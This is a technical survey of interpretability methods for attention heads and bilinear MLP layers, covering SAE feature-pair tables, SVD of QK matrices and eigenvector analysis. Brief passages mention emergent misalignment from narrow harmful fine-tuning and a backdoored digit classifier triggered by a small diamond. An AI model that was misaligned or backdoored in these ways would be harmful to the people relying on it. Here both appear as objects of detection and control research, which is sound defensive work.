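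The pair table helped interpret one of these dense query features. The texts that activated it most had nothing obvious in common, but one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker at the start of a text. Heads often attend to this marker when there is nothing useful to copy, so the query feature may switch them off. Wynroe and Sharkey found many other features and pairs "extremely opaque".

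It is unclear whether the method would work on larger models, because it has to build the full table before the mask can shrink it. With dictionaries of 24,576 features, each head would need 604 million entries, and a layer of 12 heads would need more than seven billion.

### Rules for what a head writes

One way to avoid building the full table is to start from a head's output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small, then looked for pairs of input features that activate each output feature.

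Each candidate pair has a value score and an attention score. The value score measures how strongly the key feature promotes the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score is the pair's entry in the pair table. Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and then, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 candidates out of 604 million possible pairs.

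They then rank the candidates in one of two ways. The first multiplies the two scores and needs no text. The second measures, on a small sample of text, how much the output feature would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly. The second method ranks pairs lower if they never occur together, but it can't recover useful pairs that the weights-only search missed. Some candidates look like interference. For example, for an output feature that responds to "If … then", the highest-scoring queries for the key "Both" include the fragment "én" and features for two particular positions in the text.

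Each surviving pair becomes a skip-gram rule that the output feature should be active if the key feature was active earlier in the text and the query feature is active now. One rule, "If" followed later by "then", explains most of the behavior of the output feature just mentioned. Another output feature, which responds to text about vehicles, needs more rules, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "accelerate".

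Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen output features per head. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. Ranking by the effect on the output captured more of the true activations with fewer rules but also produced more false positives.

But the test is lenient. Half of the examples are the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the other half are random texts that don't activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test rarely includes near misses. Few random examples end in "then", so a rule that ignored "If" and looked only for "then" might do almost as well. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the pair matters rather than just one of its members.

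The total number of rules isn't small either. If all 2,048 output features of a head needed 100 rules each, the head would have about 200,000, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would have more than 29 million. Some pairs would appear in rules for several output features, so the number of distinct pairs could be much lower.

Skip-gram rules also miss the effects of competition between keys. One output feature in the first layer is active when "://" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "com", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, the feature's activation drops. The query "com" has an attention score of 0.097 with "twitter" and 0.079 with "://", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://", which promotes the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. It involves three features, and a list of pairs would show two positive attention scores but not that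 attention to "twitter" weakens the effect of "://".

Their search, which used only the weights, found such a distractor for more than a quarter of the output features in the first layer and for a larger share in later layers. They also checked actual text. Between 5 and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. Each copy of the distracting word added to the start of a text, up to four, lowered the activation further.

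They also found a few counting rules, in which the number of occurrences matters. For example, one output feature becomes more active as the word "games" appears more often.

The method assumes that the key feature that attracts attention also promotes the output, which isn't always true. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position, then copy the information that the token is an adjective. The rules also use only one feature per token, although the sum of several pair terms may determine whether the head attends. Friedman and colleagues measured how well short lists of pairs predict when an output feature is active, but left open how much of the attention score those pairs explain.

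### Pair potentials from the weights alone

Liu and Deng find important pairs without using any text. They compute the pair table for each head in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and treat each row as a set of attention scores. The softmax of a row then gives the share of attention that each key feature in the dictionary would receive from that row's query feature.

They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. A key hub is a feature that receives more than 25% on average from the ten queries that attend to it most, again in at least one head. These are the average shares across layers:

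| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

Half of the features in Gemma 2 9B count as specialists because they pass the test in at least one of 16 heads. Most pass it in only a few heads, so the result doesn't show that they interact with only ten others overall. Even with one list of ten keys each, the specialists would form about 88,000 pairs in each layer.

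The simulated attention also depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Liu and Deng normalize each feature's direction separately, which gives it about the length the model would give the whole residual stream vector. In a real text, a feature makes up only part of that vector. If one key out of 16,384 scores 15 and all the others score zero, the softmax gives that key 99.5% of the attention. If each feature made up only a fifth of its vector, the score would be 25 times smaller, or 0.6, and the key's share would be 0.01%.

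Liu and Deng show that features rank in nearly the same order with and without this normalization. This supports their comparisons between features, but the 95% threshold depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Other parts of the method also make specialists harder to find. In a real text, a key competes only with the features active at the available tokens, but here it competes with the entire dictionary. Liu and Deng suggest that this wider competition is one reason for the low figures in Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionary has 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma 2 9B's. A larger dictionary may also split one property among several features, each with a weaker score. The percentages therefore depend partly on the dictionaries and can't be used to compare the models directly.

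They tested the specialists by removing one feature at a time from a text that activates it strongly. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of similar length, but passed neither test. Removing the specialist changed the head's attention more than removing the comparison feature in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, and its effect was typically at least 43 times as large. The weights therefore identify features that influence attention. The experiment measures the total change in attention but not which keys lost it, so it doesn't show that these features act through the ten predicted keys.

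In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues give more evidence that such interactions are useful for changing a model's behavior. They studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly much more widely. Intervening on the query-key side of their feature-level decomposition gave them nearly 40% more control over this behavior than conventional steering did. The result doesn't show how many interactions a head normally relies on.

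### Weighting pairs by how often they meet

Since Liu and Deng use no activations, their ten strongest keys may include features that are never active together with the query feature. A simple correction is to give more weight to pairs that are often active together. Anthropic has done this for connections between features in different layers, with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the corrected weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the texts used to measure the activations. A pair that is rare in those texts but important elsewhere would receive too little weight.

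In their one-layer model, Turner and colleagues measured more directly how much each weight affects the output, averaging over about 537 million tokens. For the weights from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but the median effect was 10,000 times smaller than the largest, so the effects were much more concentrated than the weights. The effects declined gradually, with no gap between weights that mattered and weights that didn't.

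The number of weights to keep therefore depends on how much accuracy a researcher is willing to lose. Across the whole model, removing the 85% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.1 nats, ten times the increase from removing 70%. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would allow a sparser description.

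## Choosing directions in which few pairs interact

How many feature pairs matter depends on which directions a researcher treats as features. For a single attention head, the singular value decomposition (SVD) of its weights gives directions with no cross terms, so each direction at the query interacts with exactly one direction at the key. This method needs no training and no dictionary of features. But because the directions come from the weights alone, they may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

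### One product per direction

The SVD writes a head's QK matrix Ω as a sum:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The left directions u₁, u₂, … belong to the query side and are perpendicular to one another. The right directions v₁, v₂, … belong to the key side and are also perpendicular to one another. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are positive numbers that give the strength of each match. If r is the residual-stream vector at the query and s is the one at the key, then

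score = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s)

Each left direction uᵢ multiplies only the right direction vᵢ with the same index, so a head of dimension 64 has at most 64 products, however large its pair table is. *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that the left directions generally differ from the right ones.

With a QK matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a query-side vector (3, 1) and a key-side vector (1, 2), the score in the original coordinates is a sum of four products, 6 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 17. Because this matrix is symmetric, its SVD gives the same directions on both sides, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with singular values 3 and 1. In these directions, the score is a sum of only two products, 18 − 1 = 17.

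The limit of 64 comes from the head's size rather than from anything the model learned, because the dot product of the head's query and key is already a sum of 64 products. Rotating the query and key in the same way gives 64 different products with the same sum. The SVD picks out a set of directions that are perpendicular in the residual stream on both the query side and the key side. If the singular values all differ, this set is unique, apart from signs. The remaining questions are whether far fewer than 64 products matter and whether the directions mean anything.

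### The weights use most of the available directions

If a few singular values were much larger than the rest, a few directions might describe the head on any text. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, measured this in 9,512 heads from 14 open models, using the participation ratio:

(Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

The ratio is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and equals the head dimension if all are equal. The heads had dimensions of 64, 80 or 128. Their median ratio was 48.5, and fewer than 1% had a ratio below 2.

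O'Desky did find that trained QK matrices resemble rank-one matrices in another respect. He describes each matrix by a "profile" of four shares that add up to one. The first is the share of the antisymmetric part, which changes sign when query and key are swapped. The other three describe how far the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part balance, and how much positive or negative excess is left over. In 13 of the 14 models, the profiles cluster near those of rank-one matrices.

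A matrix's profile doesn't determine its rank, however. The identity matrix has full rank, yet it has the same profile as a rank-one matrix that matches a single direction with itself. Random matrices also have profiles close to those of the rank-one family, clustered at the family's midpoint. O'Desky proves that large symmetric matrices have profiles close to a related set when their positive and negative eigenvalues have the same distribution up to scale, which is roughly true of trained heads. He considers the pattern only partly explained. The pattern gives no reason to expect that a few directions can describe a head.

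### Few products on a given input

A head can have many strong directions and still use only a few of them at a time. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts mention two people and end where the model has to name the one mentioned only once. For example, after "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly".

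They split each attention score into its 64 products and found the largest set whose sum was zero or less, which they treated as noise. Usually 20 or fewer products were left, often only two or three. The counts were also small on 256 short pieces of ordinary text.

The number of directions depended on the head's job:

| What the head does | Directions it uses |
|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
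| Steers later heads away from the repeated name | About six |
| Attends to an earlier copy of the same token | Many |

The last head needs many directions because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them in every respect. SVD directions can make a simple rule like this look complicated.

Franco and Crovella also removed the parts of earlier heads' outputs that lay along the selected directions. This barely changed the residual stream (the cosine between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999), but nearly every removal they tested made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name.

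The rule can keep few products even when many are large. Suppose the products are 5, 4, −4, 3 and −3. The total is 5 and the last four cancel, so the rule keeps only one. Even random numbers give low counts. If 64 products followed a bell curve around zero and had a positive total of typical size, the largest five or so would reach it. The removals are better evidence that these directions matter than the counts are.

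### Why a direction might match a feature

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, used a toy model to test when the SVD recovers a model's features. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token's vector is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its activation. The model is trained to recover the features from this vector, and an attention head is trained to match a target attention pattern chosen by the researchers.

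Without the head, the features formed ten pairs, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. The researchers then trained the head to attend when feature A was present at the query and feature B at the key. Only one singular value became large, and its left direction matched A while its right direction matched B. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others, which left 18 features to share eight dimensions.

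The head needs a direction that responds to A while responding as little as possible to other features. If Σ is the sum of ffᵀ over all the features f that can occur at the query, the paper's first theorem gives this direction as

u ∝ Σ⁻¹A

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, a step called whitening, corrects for overlap between features. Suppose the only two features are A = (1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The formula gives the singular direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to C, so the head does not respond to C. This makes u a good detector of A, although its cosine with A is only 0.8. Multiplying u by Σ recovers the direction of A. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and no correction is needed.

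Ideally, the head's pair table would have a one for A and B and zeros everywhere else, but this is generally impossible with more features than dimensions. The proof therefore uses the whitened rank-one matrix, the least-squares fit to this ideal table, as the training target and shows that it is the only optimum. Because the low rank is built into the target, the theorem doesn't show that a head trained only to predict text would learn it.

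### Several pairs need perpendicular features

A second experiment used 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to attend to, with target scores ranging from 26 down to 7. Each of the 40 features in these pairs matched a singular direction, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores.

Such a match is possible only if the attended features on each side are nearly perpendicular, because singular directions are always perpendicular. In the toy model, training moved the features as well as the head's weights. In a run with four pairs, the left direction for the strongest pair settled at around step 1,500 and the one for the second pair at around step 4,000. The second pair's feature then shifted abruptly. The researchers suggest that features become perpendicular because this makes them easier to recover from the token's vector. Another of their theorems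 shows that a penalty on overlap makes features perpendicular in a small case.

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others takes up a whole dimension. If all 40 attended features were perpendicular to one another and to the rest, the other 60 would have to share the remaining ten dimensions. A real model has many heads that attend to different features, and it has too few dimensions for each of those features to have its own.

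The unequal targets also made the task easier. If a head responds equally strongly to the pairs A–B and C–D, and the features are perpendicular, the two singular values are equal. The SVD can then return A + C and A − C as the left directions, and B + D and B − D as the right ones, so that each direction mixes two features. Real heads probably have many singular values close together, since their participation ratios are high.

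### The test in trained models

In a trained model nobody knows the true features, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a consequence of the match. If singular directions correspond to features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few products should be large. Because the softmax compares scores, they first subtracted the average score of the other keys. They measured how concentrated the 64 products v₁, …, v₆₄ were with

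S = (average of |vₖ|)² / (average of vₖ²)

S is 1 if all the products have the same size, and 1/64, or about 0.016, if only one is nonzero. Four equal products and 60 zeros give 0.0625. Products that follow a bell curve around zero give about 0.64. Unlike the earlier count, S takes account of large products that cancel each other out.

They applied this measure to Pythia-160M, a small open model with many saved stages of training, using one prompt of the Jack and Kelly type and 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The average S fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. By the end, one to four products were typically enough to reach the full difference between the attended key's score and the average of the others, though some heads became much less sparse than others. In GPT-2 Small, most of the heads studied also needed few products, over 128 prompts.

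A few large singular values could also produce a low S. To rule this out, the researchers rotated the singular directions at random while keeping the singular values the same, and the fall in S disappeared. The largest products also often came from some of the smallest singular values, which fits O'Desky's finding that the weights are far from rank one.

The rotation changes the QK matrix, so the rotated head computes different scores and may no longer attend to the same token. A stricter control would rotate the head's queries and keys together, which keeps the original score but splits it into 64 other products. If the score were much less concentrated in a few of these products, the singular directions would be special among the ways of splitting it.

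Even then, a large product wouldn't have to correspond to a single feature. The features of real models are spread unevenly, and the researchers acknowledge that a singular direction may match a direction that many features share. They measured this unevenness in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and found values from 10 to 55, depending on the layer, where 0 means an even spread. A value of 10 means that, along some direction, the features' squared components add up to 11 times the average. The theorem that guarantees an approximate match for uneven features requires a value below about 0.2 if both sides are equally uneven, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2 Small.

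They therefore stretched the toy model's features along a random direction until they were about as uneven as GPT-2's, and retrained the head. The average cosine between a feature and the closest singular direction stayed above 0.75. Ten random perpendicular directions would already average about 0.61, because the measure takes the best match among the ten and the space has only ten dimensions. The attended features were also perpendicular to one another before the stretching, which real features may not be.

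### Describing the directions in words

Another way to test whether singular directions are meaningful is to describe what activates them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced circuits with their method, ACC++, and found that most contributions in these circuits run along one singular direction. They had a language model describe each contribution based on texts in which that contribution was strong. A judge model then selected the texts that fit the description from a mixed set.

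| Model | Contributions tested | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 31% |

A description passed this modest test if it fit the strong examples more often than random ones by a statistically significant margin. More than two thirds of the contributions in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, failed. The median accuracy of the judge's decisions was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier research. All the contributions came from 100 prompts in which the model had to choose the right one of two names.

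Some descriptions do explain how a model solves the task. GPT-2 Small's circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the right name comes first or second. In the Jack and Kelly prompt, where it comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this mark causes a later head to attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the same later head depends on more general cues about parallel structure. So the directions a head uses can change between prompts, just as its leading feature pairs can.

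### Biases and positions

The SVD splits a score neatly if the score depends on one fixed QK matrix. Many models don't meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, adds a constant bias to every query and key, which adds extra terms to the score. Franco and Crovella handled these terms by appending a 1 to each residual-stream vector and adding a row and a column to the matrix. Franco, Rohr and colleagues instead added a fixed vector to the residual stream, chosen so that the query map turns it into the query's bias. They did the same for the key, which leaves the matrix unchanged.

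Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, makes the directions harder to choose. It groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. If a pair is (1, 0) in both the query and the key before rotation, it contributes 1 to the score when the two tokens' angles are equal, 0 when they differ by a quarter turn, and −1 when they differ by half a turn. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance between the tokens, each with its own singular directions.

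Franco, Rohr and colleagues solve this by moving the rotation into the residual-stream vectors. If W is the query map, W⁺ its pseudoinverse and R the rotation for the token's position, they multiply the vector by

M = W R W⁺

before applying the query map. Because W⁺W is the identity, the result is the correctly rotated query. A similar matrix works for the key. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* pictures the two repairs as shifting or rotating each token's vector before the head projects it. The scores come out exactly right, and each head needs only one SVD.

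The repair requires query and key maps that preserve all of the head's dimensions. The researchers checked this with the condition number, the ratio of a map's largest singular value to its smallest. The condition number was below 1,000 in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which is low enough for accurate calculation.

Although the scores are exact after the repair, the same feature corresponds to different vectors at different positions, so a direction that detects it at one position may miss it at another. The repair also uses the matrix for a distance of zero only by convention. The matrix for a distance of ten tokens would work equally well with adjusted rotations, but its singular directions would generally be different.

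The toy model suggests how one set of directions might still be useful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained a version with RoPE on sequences of 16 tokens. Features whose effect didn't depend on distance ended up in the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly, where position makes little difference. The singular directions of the distance-zero matrix still matched these features, and they also matched a pair of features whose effect did depend on distance.

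### More features than directions

In an attention head of dimension 64, at most 64 feature pairs can have their own singular directions. Real heads probably respond to more pairs than that, since Wynroe and Sharkey's masks left thousands of feature pairs per head in GPT-2 Small.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella explored this case with a head of dimension 5 and up to ten pairs to attend to. The strongest pairs kept their own directions, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value. If the pairs A–B and C–D share a direction, the head also gives a score to A with D and to C with B, so scores along that direction don't distinguish the right partners from the wrong ones. An SVD of this head would identify its strongest pairs but merge the weak ones. It is unknown whether real heads with hundreds of relevant features behave the same way.

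### Comparing matched and mismatched tokens

A researcher who already has a property in mind can search for the directions that carry it, even if there are several. Lee and colleagues do this by comparing keys that match a query in the property with keys that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key, average the results over many examples, and subtract:

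ΔC = average(q k⁺ᵀ) − average(q k⁻ᵀ)

Here q is the query, k⁺ is a matching key and k⁻ is a mismatching key. Lee and colleagues call the difference a contrastive covariance.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of every query and key is a property that is equally often 1 and −1, and the second is always 1. Matching keys give a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and mismatching keys give one with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the second table from the first gives rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which removes the constant coordinate and leaves only the property.

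An SVD of ΔC then gives the query and key directions that carry the property. Lee and colleagues define the rank of ΔC as the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the sum of its squared entries.

They first tested the method on small heads that had to pick the right item out of 16 by two hidden properties, each with several independent parts. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two properties together fit into the head's dimensions. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in shared dimensions and the method gave wrong ranks. The SVD of the weights also has trouble when a head has more to represent than it has dimensions.

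Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In one task, the prompt lists items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then asks about one category. They chose the three heads that attended most selectively to items in that category. In Llama, each of five categories had a rank of 1. Swapping the keys' components in the five-dimensional space of these categories moved attention from one category to another, such as from fruits to animals. The effect was much greater than with a random five-dimensional space, but some attention stayed on the original category.

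The rank of 1 results partly from the design. The question in every example for a category is about that category, so the queries are likely to be similar. If they were identical, ΔC would be that one query multiplied by the average difference between the keys, which always has rank 1. Finding five dimensions for five categories also doesn't show how many dimensions a head would need for hundreds of categories.

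The other task gives more information about rank. Each prompt places nine objects in nine labeled boxes and asks which box contains one of them. Lee and colleagues kept nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. These heads combined two ways of finding it:

| What the head matches | Rank |
|---|---|
| The object's place in the order | Usually 2 or 3 |
| The object's identity | Usually 9 or 10 |

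The ranks leveled off as the researchers added more objects. Swapping either the order components or the identity components moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. At most about 13 of a Llama head's 128 dimensions therefore account for most of the choice between boxes in these prompts.

These ranks don't measure the number of pair terms. If a dictionary had a separate feature for each object, matching "jam" with "jam" and "pen" with "pen" would be different pair terms, but both could use the same ten dimensions.

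The method can also split an attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In the example Lee and colleagues show, order and identity don't explain the whole score. If the directions for the two properties overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever property the researcher removes first. The method only finds properties that someone has thought to contrast, so it can't show how many others the head uses.

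## Bilinear MLPs read from their weights

A bilinear layer is easier to analyze than an attention head because it multiplies two linear projections of the same vector and applies no softmax. Each output can be written as a weighted sum of squares along one set of perpendicular directions, with no cross terms. Researchers can find these directions from the weights, without running the model. In small image classifiers and language models, a few squares often reproduce much of an output. But this doesn't mean that few feature pairs matter, because a single square can contain more than a thousand products of features.

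### From products to squares

To study one output of a bilinear layer, a researcher picks an output direction, such as an SAE feature or the direction that raises the score of one token. For an input vector x, the output along this direction is

Σₐ cₐ (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ

Here wₐ and vₐ are the weights of hidden unit a's two linear readings, and cₐ measures how strongly that unit writes in the chosen direction. The entry Qᵢⱼ is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ.

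As with two features, only the sum of Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ affects the output, so the interaction matrix is the symmetric part of Q, (Q + Qᵀ)/2. For example, if Q has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), the interaction matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). For the input (1, 3), both matrices give an output of 22.

Stacking the interaction matrices for all outputs gives a three-way array called the bilinear tensor. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when the symmetric parts of their tensors match, even if their weights differ. They use this to measure how similar two networks are without any data. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Their measure detected the change, but comparing outputs on clean images did not.

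A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. In these directions, the output is

Σₖ λₖ (eₖ·x)²

In the example, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1 and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The output is again 24 − 2 = 22, but each direction now multiplies only itself. For any given number of directions, keeping those with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude gives the closest approximation to the interaction matrix.

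Because of the square, an input that points along an eigenvector has the same effect as one that points the opposite way, so each eigenvector describes two opposite patterns. Either pattern alone gives a large squared value, but the two cancel if they are equally present.

Sharkey proposed these layers because features interact in them only in pairs. In an ordinary MLP, a hidden unit might compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the result is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, so no pair has any effect on its own. A single bilinear layer can't compute this function. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* contains no experiments, but Sharkey suggests studying the tensor's largest coefficients or decomposing the tensor. He hopes researchers could then understand how a layer builds its features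 without listing them all. Pearce and colleagues carried out the experiments in a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

### An AND takes two squares

The simplest interaction is an AND, an output that is active only when two features are both present. If the features x and y are each 0 or 1, their product xy is an AND. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. As squares, the product is

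xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

| x | y | (x + y)²/4 | −(x − y)²/4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. When both are present, the negative square is zero and the positive one is four times as large. So one feature pair needs two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

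A single square can also expand into many products. For example, (x + y)² equals x² + 2xy + y², which contains three distinct products. The square of a sum of 50 active features contains 1,275.

### Three analyses, depending on the known features

Pearce and colleagues describe three ways to study a layer, which require different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Features the researcher already has | Method | Result |
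|---|---|---|
| For the input and the output | Rewrite the tensor in terms of these features | A symmetric pair table for each output feature |
| For the output only | Compute the eigenvectors of each interaction matrix | A list of input directions for each output feature |
| None | Apply an SVD to the whole tensor | Output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) applied the first method earlier, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, to tokens instead of SAE features. They trained a one-layer transformer on simple children's stories and looked for pairs of tokens that raise the score of a quotation mark, where one token arrives through a particular attention head and the other is the current token. Of the 100 pairs with the largest coefficients, 99 combined a verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or a colon.

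For the third method, Pearce and colleagues write each output's interaction matrix as one long row and apply an SVD to the table of rows. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the strongest output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. Weaker directions were harder to describe. The researchers found the results no easier to interpret than those of the second method, which studies one digit at a time.

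### Handwritten digits

Most of the evidence that eigenvectors can be meaningful comes from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier with a linear map from the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a linear map to a score for each digit. In such a shallow model, every eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of pixels that a person can look at.

Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction clearly differ from zero. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvalues correspond to patterns for the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two to patterns for the lower part. The patterns with negative eigenvalues are less intuitive but generally match shapes that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

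In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model of width 300 and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Each digit has its own ten eigenvectors, while the 300 hidden units are shared by all ten digits, so the saving is only from 300 products to 100 squares. The ICLR paper reports a loss of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors, about one of the 10,000 test images.

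The top eigenvectors were also similar when the researchers trained the same model again from a different starting point. The cosine similarity between runs was 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size, whereas two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The eigenvectors were less similar between models of very different sizes, with cos

ine similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 for the closest matches between a model of width 30 and one of width 300.

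The low rank partly depends on how the researchers trained the model. They found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes many of the small eigenvalues. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels had the opposite effect, because the model needed the same pattern in several positions. The main text reports that adding more noise to the images lowers the rank, but a measurement in the appendix contradicts this, showing a larger number of important eigenvectors.

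When the classifier is trained without noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely on in the training data. As with an attention head's largest coefficients, a direction can look important in the weights even though real inputs rarely activate it. Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors by using them alone to design faint patterns on those edge pixels. The patterns made the classifier mistake other digits for the target digit more often than randomly rearranged versions did. The eigenvectors therefore reveal real behavior of the model, including some that ordinary test images would miss.

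Researchers also tested the method on a task whose right answer they knew in advance. They trained a classifier to detect images that resemble either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. The interaction matrix had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. This task suits the method unusually well because a single squared term measures a match with either of two opposite patterns.

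Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the digit analysis with a modified layer that passes one of the two readings through a new activation function. Again, a few eigenvectors per digit dominated, and the most important ones had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. Because the new layer isn't purely quadratic, its eigenvectors don't give the output exactly.

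Some simple tasks have no low-rank solution. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained bilinear layers to add two numbers modulo 97. An ideal output for the answer 10 would be 1 for each of the 97 pairs of numbers that add up to 10 modulo 97, and 0 for all other pairs. If every number has its own input feature, this output is the sum of 97 separate ANDs. Its interaction matrix has 194 nonzero eigenvalues, all of the same size, so a few eigenvectors can't approximate it well. A trained layer can use fewer eigenvectors, because it only needs to give the right answer the highest score.

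Nema and colleagues also prove that, under idealized training, the components of an interaction matrix develop independently. This might explain why training produces clean eigenvectors, but the proof assumes that the layer's components are already aligned with the task's.

### A circuit for "not good"

In language models, the output directions usually come from SAEs. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Their SAEs have 2,048 features, with 30 active at a time. Their main example is an output feature in layer 4 that activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. In one story, a girl's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder "because it was not safe". The context is negative, but after "not" the model has to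 predict a positive word.

The researchers call this the not-good feature. A second feature, not-bad, does the reverse, and the two point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.975).

The not-good feature's strongest interactions form an AND between two groups of input features. Features in one group, with labels such as "dangerous actions" and "a bad turn", make negative words more likely. Those in the other group mark negation. Pairs of features from different groups have large positive coefficients, while each feature's coefficient with itself is negligible. A feature for positive sentiment has the opposite sign.

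The 15 interactions shown in the paper are much larger than typical ones, which have a standard deviation of 0.004. Some large values are expected, however, because this output has about 2.1 million feature pairs. If their coefficients followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the largest would be about 0.02. The sensible grouping of the top features is therefore better evidence than the size of their interactions.

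Two eigenvalues stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, much as the example of the AND would predict. Suppose the two eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of two perpendicular directions, scaled to length 1. If n is the component of the input along the negation direction and s the component along the negative-sentiment direction, the two squares add up to

0.62 (n + s)²/2 − 0.66 (n − s)²/2 = 1.28ns − 0.02n² − 0.02s²

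The product of n and s is by far the largest term. The result is −0.02 when n = 1 and s = 0, but 1.24 when both are 1.

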